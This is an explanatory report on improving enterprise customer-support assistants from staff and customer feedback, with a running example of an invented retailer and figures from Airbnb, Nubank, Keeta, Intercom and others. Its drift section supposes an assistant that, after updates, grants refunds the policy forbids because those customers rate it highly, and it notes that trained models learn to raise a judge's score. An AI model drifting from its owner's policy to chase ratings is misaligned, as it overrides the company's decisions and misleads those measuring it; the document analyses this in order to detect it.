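# Tuning enterprise AI assistants with human feedback and self-improvement, and keeping them on course

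## What an enterprise assistant consists of and how feedback changes it

An enterprise AI assistant is a software system that answers questions on a company's behalf. It is built around a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text how to continue a piece of writing. The company adds instructions, documents and links to its own records so that the model can give usable replies about an order, a bank card or a holiday allowance. After launch, the company records how customers and staff react to the replies, and engineers or other programs use this feedback to keep adjusting the system. These adjustments fix mistakes, but they can also make the assistant behave in ways the company did not intend.

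The three common kinds of enterprise assistant differ in who reads their replies first. Some draft replies for human customer service agents. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot of Airbnb's assistant in which 40 agents saw two suggested replies side by side and recorded which they preferred and whether they used it. Other assistants answer customers directly. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million users, has deployed five of these, for matters ranging from lost cards to overdue loans. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes another, used in seven regions by Keeta, the food-delivery service of the Chinese company Meituan. The third kind answers employees' questions from internal documents. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles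 and colleagues, 2025) describes one that NVIDIA provides for more than 30,000 staff.

A human agent who notices a bad draft loses a few seconds, but a bad reply sent straight to a customer can lose the customer's trust. In banking, a single wrong action can lose a significant sum.

The running example is an invented retailer that has 100,000 customer conversations a month. Its assistant handles 60,000 of them alone, and human agents handle the other 40,000 with replies the assistant suggests. Under its written policy, the retailer refunds damaged goods within 30 days and refuses most other late refunds.

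### One message through the parts

Twelve days after delivery, a customer of the retailer writes that a lamp arrived cracked and asks for a refund. Products handle such a message differently, but Intercom's *The Fin AI Engine*, the vendor's account of its customer assistant Fin, describes a fairly typical order of steps.

Software first filters out requests for confidential information, attempts at manipulation and questions unrelated to the business. It then rewrites the message so that it works as a search query, since customers often leave out important details. Next, it runs two checks for rules the company has set in advance, such as a fixed procedure for complaints or a ready-made answer to a particular question.

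Document search comes next. A search model collects passages from help articles, files, web pages and past conversations. A ranking model then scores them and passes the top few to the language model. If a customer asks to return a damaged item and the page on change-of-mind returns outranks the page on damaged goods, the language model will write a fluent refusal based on a real company document. The error is in the ranking, so improving the language model won't fix it.

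The retrieved passages are only part of the input from which the language model writes its reply. At Nubank, the input also contains instructions that set the assistant's role, tone and legal limits; routines, which are step-by-step procedures the bank has translated from its human staff's manuals; and ready-made wording for common situations. Tool descriptions list the company systems the model can use, for example to look up an order or issue a refund. A working memory holds the facts and tool results gathered so far and the current step of the routine, so the assistant does not have to ask for an order number twice.

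For the cracked lamp, the model looks up the order, finds the delivery date and applies the 30-day rule. It can then answer, ask the customer to clarify, or issue the refund through a tool. Models sometimes repeat a tool call after a time-out, which could refund the customer twice. To prevent this, Nubank builds its action tools so that a second identical call has no further effect.

Fin checks the reply against the customer's question and the company's documents before sending it. If the reply fails, the conversation goes to a person. Nubank's assistants hand the whole conversation to a human agent when a case falls outside their routines, when they cannot retrieve the data they need, or when confidence in the reply is low. The retailer's 40,000 assisted conversations follow much the same path, except that the reply ends up as a draft on a human agent's screen.

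The phrase "the model" can be misleading because an assistant may use several. Fin now divides this path among nine specialised models, including one that interprets customers' reactions and one that decides whether to continue, offer a human agent or hand over immediately.

### Which parts can change, and how fast

Written instructions are the fastest part of an assistant to change. Jiang and colleagues explain that business rules, tool descriptions and instructions reach the model through its input, so a revision takes effect without changing the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Nubank gives each component its own version number and can replace one step of a routine without touching the rest. Gupta and colleagues add that such a repair does not require retesting the whole set of instructions. That looks optimistic, because the components share one input, and a new sentence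 about damaged goods may well alter how the model treats late returns. At a minimum, a company needs a timestamped record of who edited what, like the one Intercom's *View the Fin changelog* describes.

How quickly an assistant picks up changes to a document depends on where the document is stored. Fin's *Knowledge Sources* (2023) says that replies reflect an updated source instantly, but in practice this is true only of some sources. In *How turn off chatbot content auto syncing?*, an Intercom support engineer told Anastasio that articles written in Intercom's own system update at once and outside web pages update weekly. Under the current rules in Fin's *Sync and manage websites*, Fin re-reads websites weekly, or every 14 days if they are heavy to process, and customers can refresh them manually at any time. After a website's first 90 days, scheduled re-reading stops if no reply has drawn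 on the site for 90 days, but the assistant can still use the old pages, which may be out of date. Cloudflare, which sells a document-search service, refreshes its index every six hours by default and lets customers choose any interval from 15 minutes to 24 hours.

Search and ranking models need retraining. At Airbnb, an update based on separately collected annotations took three months. Once human agents annotated replies during their normal work, Zhao and colleagues could retrain the search, ranking and writing models in weeks.

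The language model itself can now change almost as often. Keeta put six versions of its own model into service between 30 July and 15 October 2026, each for one to two weeks. If a company rents its assistant, the vendor may change the model without the company doing anything. When Fin replaced its main answering model, one large client's resolution rate rose overnight from 68% to 75%, by Fin's own figures in *The age of vertical models is here*. A resolution is a conversation counted as having solved the customer's problem. It is "confirmed" if the customer says so and "assumed" if the customer just leaves, and Fin's figure does not separate the two. A shift of that size would reclassify 4,200 of the retailer's 60,000 unassisted conversations each month.

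Handover rules can change as quickly as any other written guidance if the model that applies them rereads them each time. Working memory can change without a release because the assistant writes to it during a conversation.

### From a reply to a release

Feedback turns into a changed assistant through a loop of seven steps. The cracked lamp shows how they connect.

1. Reply: the assistant takes the request for a change of mind and refuses the refund.
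2. Signal: the customer gives one star, or writes again the next day and reaches a human agent, who grants the refund. Each of these is a feedback signal, meaning anything the company records about a reply and takes as evidence of its quality.
3. Screening: a person or another model checks that the reply really was wrong. A customer may give one star because the courier was rude.
4. Diagnosis: someone finds the part that failed, which might be the ranking, an ambiguous instruction or the language model.
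5. Change: the company repairs that part.
6. Test: the new version answers a fixed test set, a collection of cases with agreed correct behaviour that the company never trains on and uses for every version.
7. Release: the new version serves a small share of customers before it serves them all. Nubank starts with 1–5% of traffic. If results worsen, the company withdraws it.

Many corrections never get past the second step. In the Hindustan Times, Mukesh Bansal, chief executive of the vendor NuPlay AI, describes a case much like the lamp, in which a human agent corrects a misjudged damaged-item claim and weeks later the system misjudges a near-identical one because nobody changed the assistant. The case is an illustration, and Bansal has a commercial interest in the problem, but this kind of failure does happen.

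Failures need to be diagnosed as a separate step before they are repaired, because the wrong repair can do harm. Jiang and colleagues train their model only on failures that they trace to the model itself. For other failures, they revise the faulty rule, repair the broken tool, or recalibrate the inspection if its verdict was unfounded. They argue that training the model on failures caused by a broken tool would teach it to work around the tool.

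The loop can also run at two speeds. When a test fails at Nubank, the team immediately edits the instructions and tests again without waiting for results from customers. Live results arrive more slowly and prompt larger changes, such as adding a routine after handovers rise for a recently launched product.

### The terms for changing a model

One way to repair a model's weights is fine-tuning, which means training the existing model further on a company's own examples, such as refund conversations that experienced human agents handled well. A preference pair is two replies to the same message, one of which a person or a program has marked as better. Airbnb's human agents produce such pairs whenever they choose between two drafts.

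A reward model learns from many such judgements to predict how people would rate a reply, so it can score replies that nobody has rated. In reinforcement learning, the assistant's model writes replies, each reply receives a score, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score can come from a reward model or from what happens after the reply. VentureBeat reports that Intercom based its reinforcement learning on whether issues were actually resolved. Developers often penalise the assistant's model for departing from an earlier version of itself, called the reference model.

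A model judge is a language model that grades the replies of another model, or its own, usually against written criteria. Nubank uses model judges to compare versions before release. Microsoft (2026) offers them as graders during training, where the model learns to raise the score the judge gives it, so the judge's biases matter much more. Gupta and colleagues list several known biases, including a preference for long answers and for the judge's own writing.

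### Learning from people, self-improvement and stored corrections

The label "self-improving" covers quite different products. In the simplest case, the assistant learns from people. Customers or staff judge its replies, and the company changes the assistant to fit those judgments. Airbnb's system works this way. Shukla and colleagues call NVIDIA's system self-improving, but it also learns from people, since employees rated the replies and specialists helped to correct the errors.

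In a self-improvement loop, the assistant's own outputs or judgements drive its next change, with little or no human input. Keeta's system only partly fits this definition. The model's own failed conversations supply the training cases, and a frozen copy of the model acts as the teacher. But an outside model finds and diagnoses the failures, because Jiang and colleagues argue that a model that diagnosed itself would reinforce its own errors. A person also approves each release. Jiang and colleagues describe the system as self-improving in its weights and training experience, but "not autonomous". The field calls this human-on-the-loop, meaning that people control what goes live but do not review every update. In a human-in-the-loop system, people review every update, while a closed loop runs without them.

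Other products only store corrections. A human agent's note that the lamp was damaged goes into a database, and the assistant's instructions and weights stay the same. The note may help later if the assistant's search finds it or somebody turns it into a rule. A related Intercom feature improves the documents without changing the model. AI suggests edits to help articles, and people review and publish them. A buyer can find out what the label means for a given product by asking what the system can change, on what evidence, with whose approval, and how the company would reverse the change.

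### Drift, and a world that has moved

An assistant drifts when successive updates move it away from the behaviour its owner has written down as intended, without anyone requesting the change. Suppose that after each monthly update the retailer's assistant grants a few more late refunds to customers who changed their minds, because those customers leave high ratings. This is drift even though the customers are pleased, because nobody requested it and the policy still forbids most of these refunds. If management had rewritten the policy to allow them, they would be correct.

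An assistant can also start giving wrong answers without changing, because its information has gone out of date. If the retailer extended its limit for damaged goods from 30 days to 45, an assistant with the old page would still refuse a claim for a cracked vase on day 40. If the system re-reads the website weekly, the error could last seven days. In that time the assistant would handle about 14,000 conversations on its own, though only some would concern damage. Refreshing the document fixes the error, so retraining the model would be wasted effort.

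Much of the literature also uses "drift" for this second problem. Zhao and colleagues, for example, use it when citing a benchmark on which unchanged models, even with document search, lost more than 20 percentage points of accuracy on news questions within a few years. Separate terms are useful because the two problems need different remedies. Jiang and colleagues treat a policy revision as an outside event, not a step in their loop. They judge each failure against the policy in force when it happened and build a new test whenever the policy changes. They warn that comparing scores from tests of different policies is not a controlled comparison.

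The retailer can separate the two by running last month's and this month's versions on the same fixed test set, under the same written policy. If the old version passes a case and the new one fails it, the update changed the behaviour. If both fail only after the retailer has revised the policy and the agreed answers, the change came from outside the assistant.

Such a comparison can catch a change in behaviour caused by a vendor's new model. When Nubank tried GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.1, the new model looked up customer data only when explicitly instructed to, whereas the old one had inferred the need from context. Adding one instruction restored the lookup.

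The definition also depends on how much the owner has written down. The retailer refuses "most" other late refunds. If the assistant grants 3% of them in January and 9% in June, nobody can show that it has drifted until the retailer lists the exceptions it meant to allow.

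## Collecting feedback from human agents

In each of the retailer's 40,000 assisted conversations a month, a human agent sends the assistant's draft, edits it or writes a new reply, and the software can record which of these happened without extra work for the agent. The company can also ask its staff which of two drafts is better and why, whether the assistant consulted the right documents, and what information it lacked. These questions take minutes to answer, but the answers can show where a fault lies, which a record of the agent's action rarely does.

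### Sent, ignored and edited drafts

When a human agent sends a draft, a trained person has judged it good enough to send to a customer at that moment. The draft may still be wrong, or worse than what the agent would have written with more time. For example, a draft about the cracked lamp might grant the refund but be vague about when the money will arrive. An agent with two other customers waiting may send it anyway, because rewriting it would take forty seconds instead of one. The log then records the same acceptance as for a perfect draft.

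*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in early 2024 on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. Alibaba gave 2,895 of 5,940 recently hired human agents an assistant whose suggestions they could send with one click, copy and edit, or ignore. On an average day, these agents sent a suggestion unchanged in 21.9% of their chats and edited one in 7.0%. One-click sending rose over the four weeks while editing stayed flat. Access to the assistant raised customer ratings slightly but made no measurable difference to how many customers came back with the same problem within three days. A rising acceptance rate is therefore poor evidence that the suggestions solve customers' problems.

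Lower-rated staff also account for a disproportionate share of acceptances. The fifth of human agents with the lowest earlier ratings used suggestions in 39.3% of chats, and the top fifth in 18.3%. If the retailer's staff behaved the same way and each fifth handled 8,000 conversations, the lowest-rated fifth would supply about 3,100 accepted drafts and the highest-rated about 1,500. An ignored draft is also weak evidence that the draft was bad, because nearly 18% of the people with access never used any suggestions. One remedy is to compare each person's choices with their usual acceptance rate. Zhao and colleagues propose giving more weight to feedback from groups that rarely supply it.

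An edit is more informative because it shows which words someone wanted to change. However, people may edit less than a company hopes. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) examined 108 reports that security analysts closed with the help of an AI companion and measured how much of each draft survived, on a scale where 50% meant a complete rewrite. Analysts kept at least 95% of the draft in 59 reports and less than 75% in 28, with fewer in between. If the retailer's staff edit in the same way, its log will hold few small corrections, and a complete rewrite does not show which sentence was the problem.

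### Choices, reasons, sources and gaps

A choice between two drafts is useful even when both are good enough to send, but it is misleading when both are bad, since one is still marked as preferred. People may also favour whichever draft they read first, so Airbnb's software shows the two in random order. Agents also rate the preferred draft as slightly better, better or significantly better, which lets the company leave near-ties out of training.

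A written reason can show what caused a judgement, but people explain rejections better than acceptances. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), participants wrote down why they accepted or rejected an AI system's suggestions for a proposal. When they rejected a suggested theory, they pointed to an irrelevance, a contradiction or a factual error in 38 comments and gave no specific ground in only 3. When they accepted a suggested interpretation, they endorsed it vaguely in 15 comments and credited it with clarity or useful detail in 13. The retailer would probably learn most by asking for a reason only when someone discards or rewrites a draft.

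When human agents mark sources as relevant or irrelevant, the company can tell a search failure from a writing failure. If an agent marks the page on change-of-mind returns as irrelevant to the cracked lamp, the company knows to look at the ranking model. Agents can mark sources carelessly, though. Zhao and colleagues describe errors such as advising a customer based on a policy and then labeling the policy document irrelevant.

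Naming missing knowledge is the most demanding feedback for staff to give, because they have to notice what they know and the assistant doesn't. It can reveal an unwritten practice or a customer record that no tool can reach, which a rating would not. Experienced people easily overlook such things. In another of the Airbnb examples, someone quotes a refund amount to the customer but forgets to record that the assistant had no access to that figure.

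### Airbnb's pilot

During their normal work, the 40 human agents in Airbnb's pilot chose between drafts, recorded whether they used one and gave their reasons. They also scored the documents behind the drafts and flagged missing knowledge. The agents served customers in the United States through a messaging channel that allowed hours for a reply, and they annotated more than 5,000 cases, about 11 a day each.

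Human reviewers and a model judge then compared these annotations with the reply the person sent. Agreement was higher than in Airbnb's older process, in which people labelled logged and simulated conversations separately from live work. It rose from 0.635 to 0.832 for preferences, from 0.721 to 0.775 for adoption, and from 0.436 to 0.923 for document relevance. The older tools could not capture missing knowledge well enough for a comparison.

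"Agreement" here means consistency, which is weaker than correctness. An agent who prefers a draft with the wrong refund deadline and then sends it still scores perfect agreement. Live annotators also have an advantage on this measure because they are describing their own reply.

Few live chats leave time for several minutes of annotation, so Zhao and colleagues also tested whether staff could annotate later. In about 2,000 cases, staff annotated either during the conversation or after it. Agreement on missing knowledge was 76.5% with immediate annotation and 63.9% with delayed annotation, perhaps because people soon forget what they had to look up. Delay barely reduced agreement on the other three annotations. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend recording missing knowledge immediately where possible and leaving the rest until the customer has a reply. Agreement on preferences was only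 about 67% in this experiment, against 83% in the main comparison, so the absolute scores are less reliable than the differences within each test.

Airbnb then trained its search, ranking and writing models on the new annotations and compared them with its earlier models and with models trained on the offline labels.

| Measure | Earlier models | Offline labels | Live annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
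| Share of relevant documents found in the top 75 | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| Share of the top 8 documents that were relevant | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| Helpfulness | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Overlap with the documents people cited | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correctness of the reply | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

In direct comparisons, human evaluators preferred the new replies 60% of the time and the old ones 33%. The rate at which staff adopted drafts rose by 4.5%. Citations improved most in relative terms but still had little overlap with the ones people chose. If the assistant cites two documents and the person cites three, with one in common, the overlap is one in four, or 0.25. The improved assistant's average overlap was about half that.

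Much of the advantage over offline labels depended on cleaning the data. A model judge removed 14.3% of the training examples for the search and ranking models and 34.5% of those for the writing model. When Airbnb turned this filter off, the share of relevant documents found fell to 0.670 and citation overlap fell to 0.112, the same scores as with offline labels, though live feedback was still faster to collect.

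The test also favoured the new method. Its cases were the most recent tenth of the live annotations, so models trained on the rest had learned from the same people using the same screen. The pilot covered only one company, 40 people and English-language support, and it was too short to show whether annotation habits deteriorate. The benefit may also be smaller for a company that starts with a strong model. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the training, helpfulness rose from 0.373 to 0.636 on a model with 3 billion weights, but only from 0.632 to 0.644 on one with 70 billion.

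### Preferred but not sent

Training Airbnb's writing model on preferences alone made its citations worse. Zhao and colleagues used pairs in which someone had called one draft better or significantly better. Helpfulness rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but citation overlap fell from 0.123 to 0.109. When they kept only the examples in which the human agent had also adopted the reply, citation overlap rose to 0.137, above its original level, but helpfulness fell to 0.718, losing two thirds of its earlier gain.

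The likely explanation is that agents apply different standards when choosing between drafts and when deciding whether to send one. Suppose the assistant offers two drafts about the lamp, one warm and fluent but based on the page about change-of-mind returns, the other curt and confused. An agent may prefer the warm one yet send neither. Training on that preference would teach the model to write more like the warm draft, whereas the adoption filter would drop the pair. Zhao and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they give no margins of error for the comparison. The filter also left less training data, which may have contributed to the difference. The result still suggests that a company should record both which draft agents prefer and whether they send it. Sending is weak evidence on its own because it is so easy, but the record can show when agents preferred a draft they were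 unwilling to use.

### How an edit becomes training data

Suppose the assistant's draft about the lamp reads: "Sorry, we can't refund you for a change of mind. Approved refunds reach your card within 24 hours." The human agent changes it to: "Sorry your lamp arrived cracked. I've refunded you in full. Approved refunds reach your card within 24 hours." The human agent has corrected the decision but missed the mistake about timing. Refunds at this retailer take five working days.

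The company can use the edited text as a target. The training example consists of the input *x* (the customer's message, the documents and the order record) and the edited reply *y′*. Fine-tuning then adjusts the model to increase

log π(*y′* | *x*),

where π(*y′* | *x*) is the probability that the model would write *y′* in response to *x*. This makes every part of the edited reply more likely. The model learns to grant the refund, and it also learns the false promise of 24 hours.

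Alternatively, the company can keep the original draft *y* and store the two as a preference pair, with *y′* marked as better. One common method then increases

log σ(β[*r*(*y′*) − *r*(*y*)]), with *r*(*y*) = log(π(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*)).

Here *r* measures how much more likely a reply has become than it was under the reference model, β sets how strongly that difference counts, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. Training raises *r* for the edited reply relative to the draft. The sentence about 24 hours appears in both replies, so its effects largely cancel out. The pair therefore trains the model to prefer the refund without strongly reinforcing the error that the human agent left in.

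This suggests that pairs should do better when people fix only part of a draft. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) derives such a trade-off mathematically and tests it with language models playing the editors. Some simulated editors applied all their hidden preferences, and others applied only a few. After training, a thorough editor revised the new replies. The table gives the amount of editing relative to reply length, so lower is better.

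| Training method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Edited text as target | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

With partial edits, training on pairs beat training on targets for both tasks. With thorough edits, neither method won consistently, and training on pairs made the summaries worse than no training at all. Combining the two methods worked very well for summaries but barely helped with emails after partial edits. A company would have to try the methods on its own data, especially since the editors were simulated and human agents get tired and rush. Misra and colleagues also analysed using reinforcement learning to reduce the amount of editing, but did not run that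 experiment.

Airbnb has used staff's real edits in production to improve the case notes its software writes while they deal with a customer. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback*, found that some edits reflected personal taste or the needs of a single case. A model judge and human reviewers therefore checked the edited notes, and a stronger model rewrote those that failed. Only before-and-after pairs that showed a clear improvement were used for training. The completeness score rose from 0.824 to 0.842 and the overall score from 0.879 to 0.885, a small gain on notes that were already good. The edits also helped immediately, because the model received the corrected notes as input for the rest of the case.

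### Facts the assistant could not have known

Human agents often have information the assistant lacks. Suppose the person handling the lamp has just spoken to the courier and adds, "The courier has confirmed that the box was dropped." The statement is true and useful, but nothing in the assistant's input supports it. Training on the edit, in either form, rewards the model for reporting a confirmation it never received.

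Such additions are common in medicine, where doctors correct notes that software drafts from their conversations with patients. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, estimated from a sample of 30,000 patient encounters that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's input did not support. They also created realistic edits to hospital discharge summaries, using details from summaries that clinicians had written, and trained three small models on them. The trained models' summaries covered more of what clinicians would include but were less faithful to the patient's records. One model's accuracy fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale.

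Jeong and colleagues largely prevented this by having another model identify the unsupported edits and reverse them before training. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten hospital stays. They judged the untrained model more faithful to the records than the model trained on raw edits in eight cases, and the model trained on filtered edits at least as faithful as the untrained one in nine. Separating general improvements from personal taste was harder, and the filter agreed with the experts only 52% of the time.

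Customer support has the same problem. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find missing knowledge without asking staff to name it. A model split 2,760 replies by human agents at the company T-Tech into 8,680 factual claims, then looked for each claim in the documents and records available to the assistant. It fully verified 74.8% of them, and about half of the unresolved ones concerned missing or incomplete customer records. Editors and developers used these gaps to write down missing rules and give the assistant access to more data.

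But removing the unsupported claims did not make the replies good training examples. An assistant trained on the cleaned-up replies addressed the customer's need in 55.2% of cases, compared with 80.4% for one trained on examples from a stronger model. Stoianov and colleagues instead used the verified claims as a checklist of facts that a good answer should contain.

### What happens to the best staff

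A company can also choose whose work the assistant learns from. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied an assistant that suggested replies to technical support staff at a large software company. Its developers fine-tuned it on past conversations labelled with outcomes, such as whether the problem was solved and how long it took. They also marked conversations by the company's top performers so that the model could learn habits that few manuals describe, such as asking more questions before diagnosing the problem.

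The company introduced the assistant gradually, so people who had it could be compared with people who did not have it yet. Across 5,172 human agents, access to the assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents improved most, by about 30%. Agents with two months' experience who had the assistant performed as well as agents with more than six months' experience who did not. Part of the improvement came from learning, since agents remained faster than they had been before getting the assistant even during outages, when they had no suggestions. Their writing also became more like that of their stronger colleagues.

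The best workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell slightly. They still followed more of the suggestions over time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that top performers may have been distracted or accepted adequate suggestions when they could have written something better. They warn that if the best workers contribute fewer original solutions, future versions of the assistant will have less to learn from when new problems arise. They found no sign of this decline during the study, as people who received later versions gained about as much in their first month as earlier users had.

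The Alibaba experiment found a larger loss of quality among the best agents. Customer ratings of the top fifth fell by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and slightly more of their customers came back with the same problem. Ni and colleagues doubt that these agents relied too much on the suggestions, because they used them least. When they did use the assistant, they spent more time away in other chats and answered more slowly, which suggests that it disrupted the way they juggled several customers. The retailer could ask strong agents to write some replies without seeing a draft if they are settling for adequate ones, or let them switch the suggestions off if the drafts interrupt their work. Either change would also produce replies that the assistant had not influenced, which matters if accepted drafts are later used as training data.

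### Workload, pay and credit

The median times for Airbnb's four annotations add up to just under six minutes a case. The averages add up to almost sixteen because a few annotations took very long. Zhao and colleagues report that participants remained about as productive as agents who did not annotate, but warn of fatigue over longer periods. They suggest rotating the task, adding breaks and replacing long forms with small optional questions. At the median times, completing all four annotations for each of the retailer's 40,000 assisted conversations would take roughly 3,800 hours a month. A random sample of 2,000 would take about 190 hours and would also prevent the most opinionated staff from supplying most of the feedback.

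Bonuses can discourage agents from giving feedback. Managers at the software company estimated that bonuses, usually for meeting targets such as chats per hour, made up 20–40% of a typical support worker's pay. Under such a scheme, an agent who spends six minutes explaining what is wrong with a draft loses time that counts toward their bonus. Paying for each annotation would encourage quick, careless ones, and rewarding agents for using suggestions would make acceptance almost worthless as evidence that a suggestion was good. The simplest solution is to set aside paid time for feedback and exclude that time from the speed targets.

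Deciding how to credit workers is harder, because the best workers' replies help train a tool that narrows their advantage over everyone else. Managers also told Brynjolfsson and colleagues that companies often raise targets once too many people meet them, so even the staff who gain most may not keep a higher bonus for long. The study had no pay data and could not show who ultimately benefited. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a worker's productivity now includes the examples they provide for the model, and that pay may need to reflect this. One manager reported that some contact centres already assign skilled staff to review the assistant's suggestions and write better ones, which makes the contribution a visible part of the job that a company can schedule and pay for.

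## Collecting feedback from customers

Customers know things that human agents don't, such as whether a refund arrived or the instructions worked. But they often can't tell whether a reply followed the company's policy, and most never say what they thought of the reply. The company therefore has to infer much of their feedback from behaviour, such as a second message, a closed chat window or a complaint two weeks later.

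### What customers do after a reply

Thumbs ratings and satisfaction surveys are easy to interpret, but few people give them. Follow-up messages are far more common. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a language model to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. In about 26.5% of messages, users retried an earlier request and added a correction, a clarification or other feedback. Another 4.8% repeated a request without adding anything, and only 1.25% expressed praise. The retailer's shares would differ, because people bring longer tasks to ChatGPT than to a shop's support chat, but praise is probably rare there too.

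If a customer who received a cracked lamp tells the assistant "No, it arrived broken", the company learns what the assistant got wrong. If the customer rephrases the question, the company learns only that the reply didn't help, possibly because the original question was unclear. A new question, such as how to recycle the box, doesn't show whether the reply helped.

A customer who leaves the conversation may be satisfied, distracted or fed up. A request for a human agent often follows a bad answer, but some people make one before the assistant has said anything useful. Repeat contact within a few days is better evidence of failure, if the company can recognise the same customer across chat, email and telephone and tell an old problem from a new one. The meaning of a refund depends on who granted it. The assistant was probably wrong to refuse a refund for the lamp if a human agent later granted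 it, and probably wrong to grant one itself to someone who changed their mind on day 50.

| Signal | Volume | Delay | Main bias | How the figure can improve without better service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs and surveys | Low | Minutes to days | People with strong feelings answer more | Very easily: a warmer tone, or asking only after easy cases |
| Follow-up messages | High | Seconds to minutes | Corrections are hard to tell from new requests | Fairly easily: replies that discourage further questions |
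| Rephrased questions | Medium | Seconds to minutes | Some first questions were unclear | Fairly easily: ending the chat early |
| Abandonment | High | Minutes to hours | Satisfied and defeated customers look alike | Very easily: counting every departure as a success |
| Requests for a person | Medium | Minutes | Some people always want a person | Very easily: hiding the option |
| Repeat contact | Medium | Days | Misses people who give up | With more effort: splitting one customer's contacts into separate records |
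| Refunds and complaints | Low | Days to weeks | Favours persistent people and large losses | With more effort: granting refunds the policy forbids |

The slower signals are generally harder to game, but they can arrive after the company has replaced the version of the assistant that caused them. A company that updates as often as Keeta has to store the version number with every reply, or it will blame the new version for the old one's mistakes.

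Some signals require no deliberate action from the customer. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) describes an experiment in which 59 paid participants asked 1,336 questions while software recorded their mouse movements and used their webcams to track where they looked. Adding these recordings raised a reward model's accuracy at predicting preferences from 55% to 64%. A shop could record mouse movements, but few customers would agree to be filmed.

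### How 80% satisfied becomes 40% positive

Ratings can mislead even when every customer who rates is honest. Suppose that 80% of the retailer's 60,000 unassisted conversations satisfy the customer, so 48,000 customers are satisfied and 12,000 are not. If 1% of the satisfied customers and 6% of the dissatisfied ones leave a rating, the retailer receives 480 positive and 720 negative ratings, and its dashboard shows 40% positive.

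Now the retailer gives the assistant a warmer tone without changing its answers. Satisfied customers feel more inclined to respond, and 2% of them leave a rating. The retailer receives 960 positive ratings and the same 720 negative ones, so the score rises to 57% even though the service has not improved.

The score can rise while service gets worse. If the warmer version also refuses more valid claims, so that only 70% of customers are satisfied, the retailer receives 840 positive and 1,080 negative ratings. The score is then 44% positive, above the original 40%, although 6,000 more customers were dissatisfied that month.

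The relationship is

positive ratings / negative ratings = (satisfied / dissatisfied) × (*p* / *q*),

where *p* is the share of satisfied customers who leave a rating and *q* is the share of dissatisfied customers who do. In the first case this gives 480/720 = 4 × 1/6. The retailer sees only the left-hand side. It cannot work out how many customers are satisfied without knowing how much more willing the dissatisfied are to rate.

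### What corrects the bias

Collecting more ratings doesn't help if the same kinds of people leave them. Doubling both response rates would produce 960 positive and 1,440 negative ratings, which is still 40% positive. A randomised comparison of the old and new tone would correctly show that the new tone raises the score, but not whether it does so by helping customers or by changing who responds.

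A random survey works only if most of the chosen customers answer. Suppose the retailer picks 1,500 conversations at random, of which 1,200 (80%) satisfied the customer. If the usual 1% of satisfied and 6% of dissatisfied customers respond, it gets 12 positive and 18 negative answers, and measured satisfaction is again 40%. If reminders and a small voucher persuade 50% of the satisfied and 60% of the dissatisfied to answer, it gets 600 positive and 180 negative answers, or 77%. This is close to the true 80% because the two response rates are now similar.

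Weighting corrects for different response rates between groups that the company can identify. If damage claims make up a tenth of conversations but a third of ratings, the retailer can give those ratings less weight. This doesn't remove the bias within damage claims, where unhappy customers still respond more often than happy ones.

Audits don't depend on customers responding. Trained reviewers read a random sample of conversations, check the customer's records and judge whether the assistant dealt with the problem correctly. If the assistant handles 80% of conversations correctly, a sample of 400 gives a margin of error of about four percentage points. If the audit result stays at 80% while the rating score jumps from 40% to 57%, the retailer can tell that customers' rating habits have changed rather than the service. The retailer needs both figures because correctness is not quite the same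 as satisfaction, and a customer can be unhappy with a correct refusal.

### When silence counts as success

A resolution rate covers every conversation, including those with customers who never rate anything, so it requires a rule for counting customers who leave without saying whether they were helped. Under Intercom's rules for Fin, described in Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a resolution is confirmed if the customer replies with something like "Ok thanks" or "That helped", and assumed if the customer leaves without asking for more help. The list price is $0.99 for either kind.

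Suppose Fin has wrongly refused to refund the cracked lamp. What the customer does next determines how Intercom counts the conversation.

| Customer's next step | Intercom's count | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Writes "Ok thanks" | Confirmed resolution | $0.99 |
| Leaves in frustration without another word | Assumed resolution | $0.99 |
| Asks for a person, and Fin hands over | Escalation | None |
| Asks for a person, but goes quiet when asked for more details | Resolution | $0.99 |
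| Returns to the same conversation later for more help | Resolution deducted | None |

The second row shows how a customer who gives up can count as a success. Intercom limits this problem by not charging when Fin detects frustration and hands over the conversation, and by not counting a conversation as resolved if it ends with an unanswered question from Fin. The deduction for customers who return to the same conversation applies even in a later billing period, but it doesn't cover those who phone or start a new chat.

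If half of the retailer's 12,000 dissatisfied customers left without asking for more help, these rules would count 6,000 failures as resolutions. That would inflate its resolution rate by ten percentage points and, at the list price, cost it $5,940 a month. Intercom puts Fin's average resolution rate at 67%, but its definition of a resolution includes customers who simply left. Buyers can at least tell confirmed resolutions from assumed ones, because Sher's *Fin AI Agent reporting* lists a separate rate for each.

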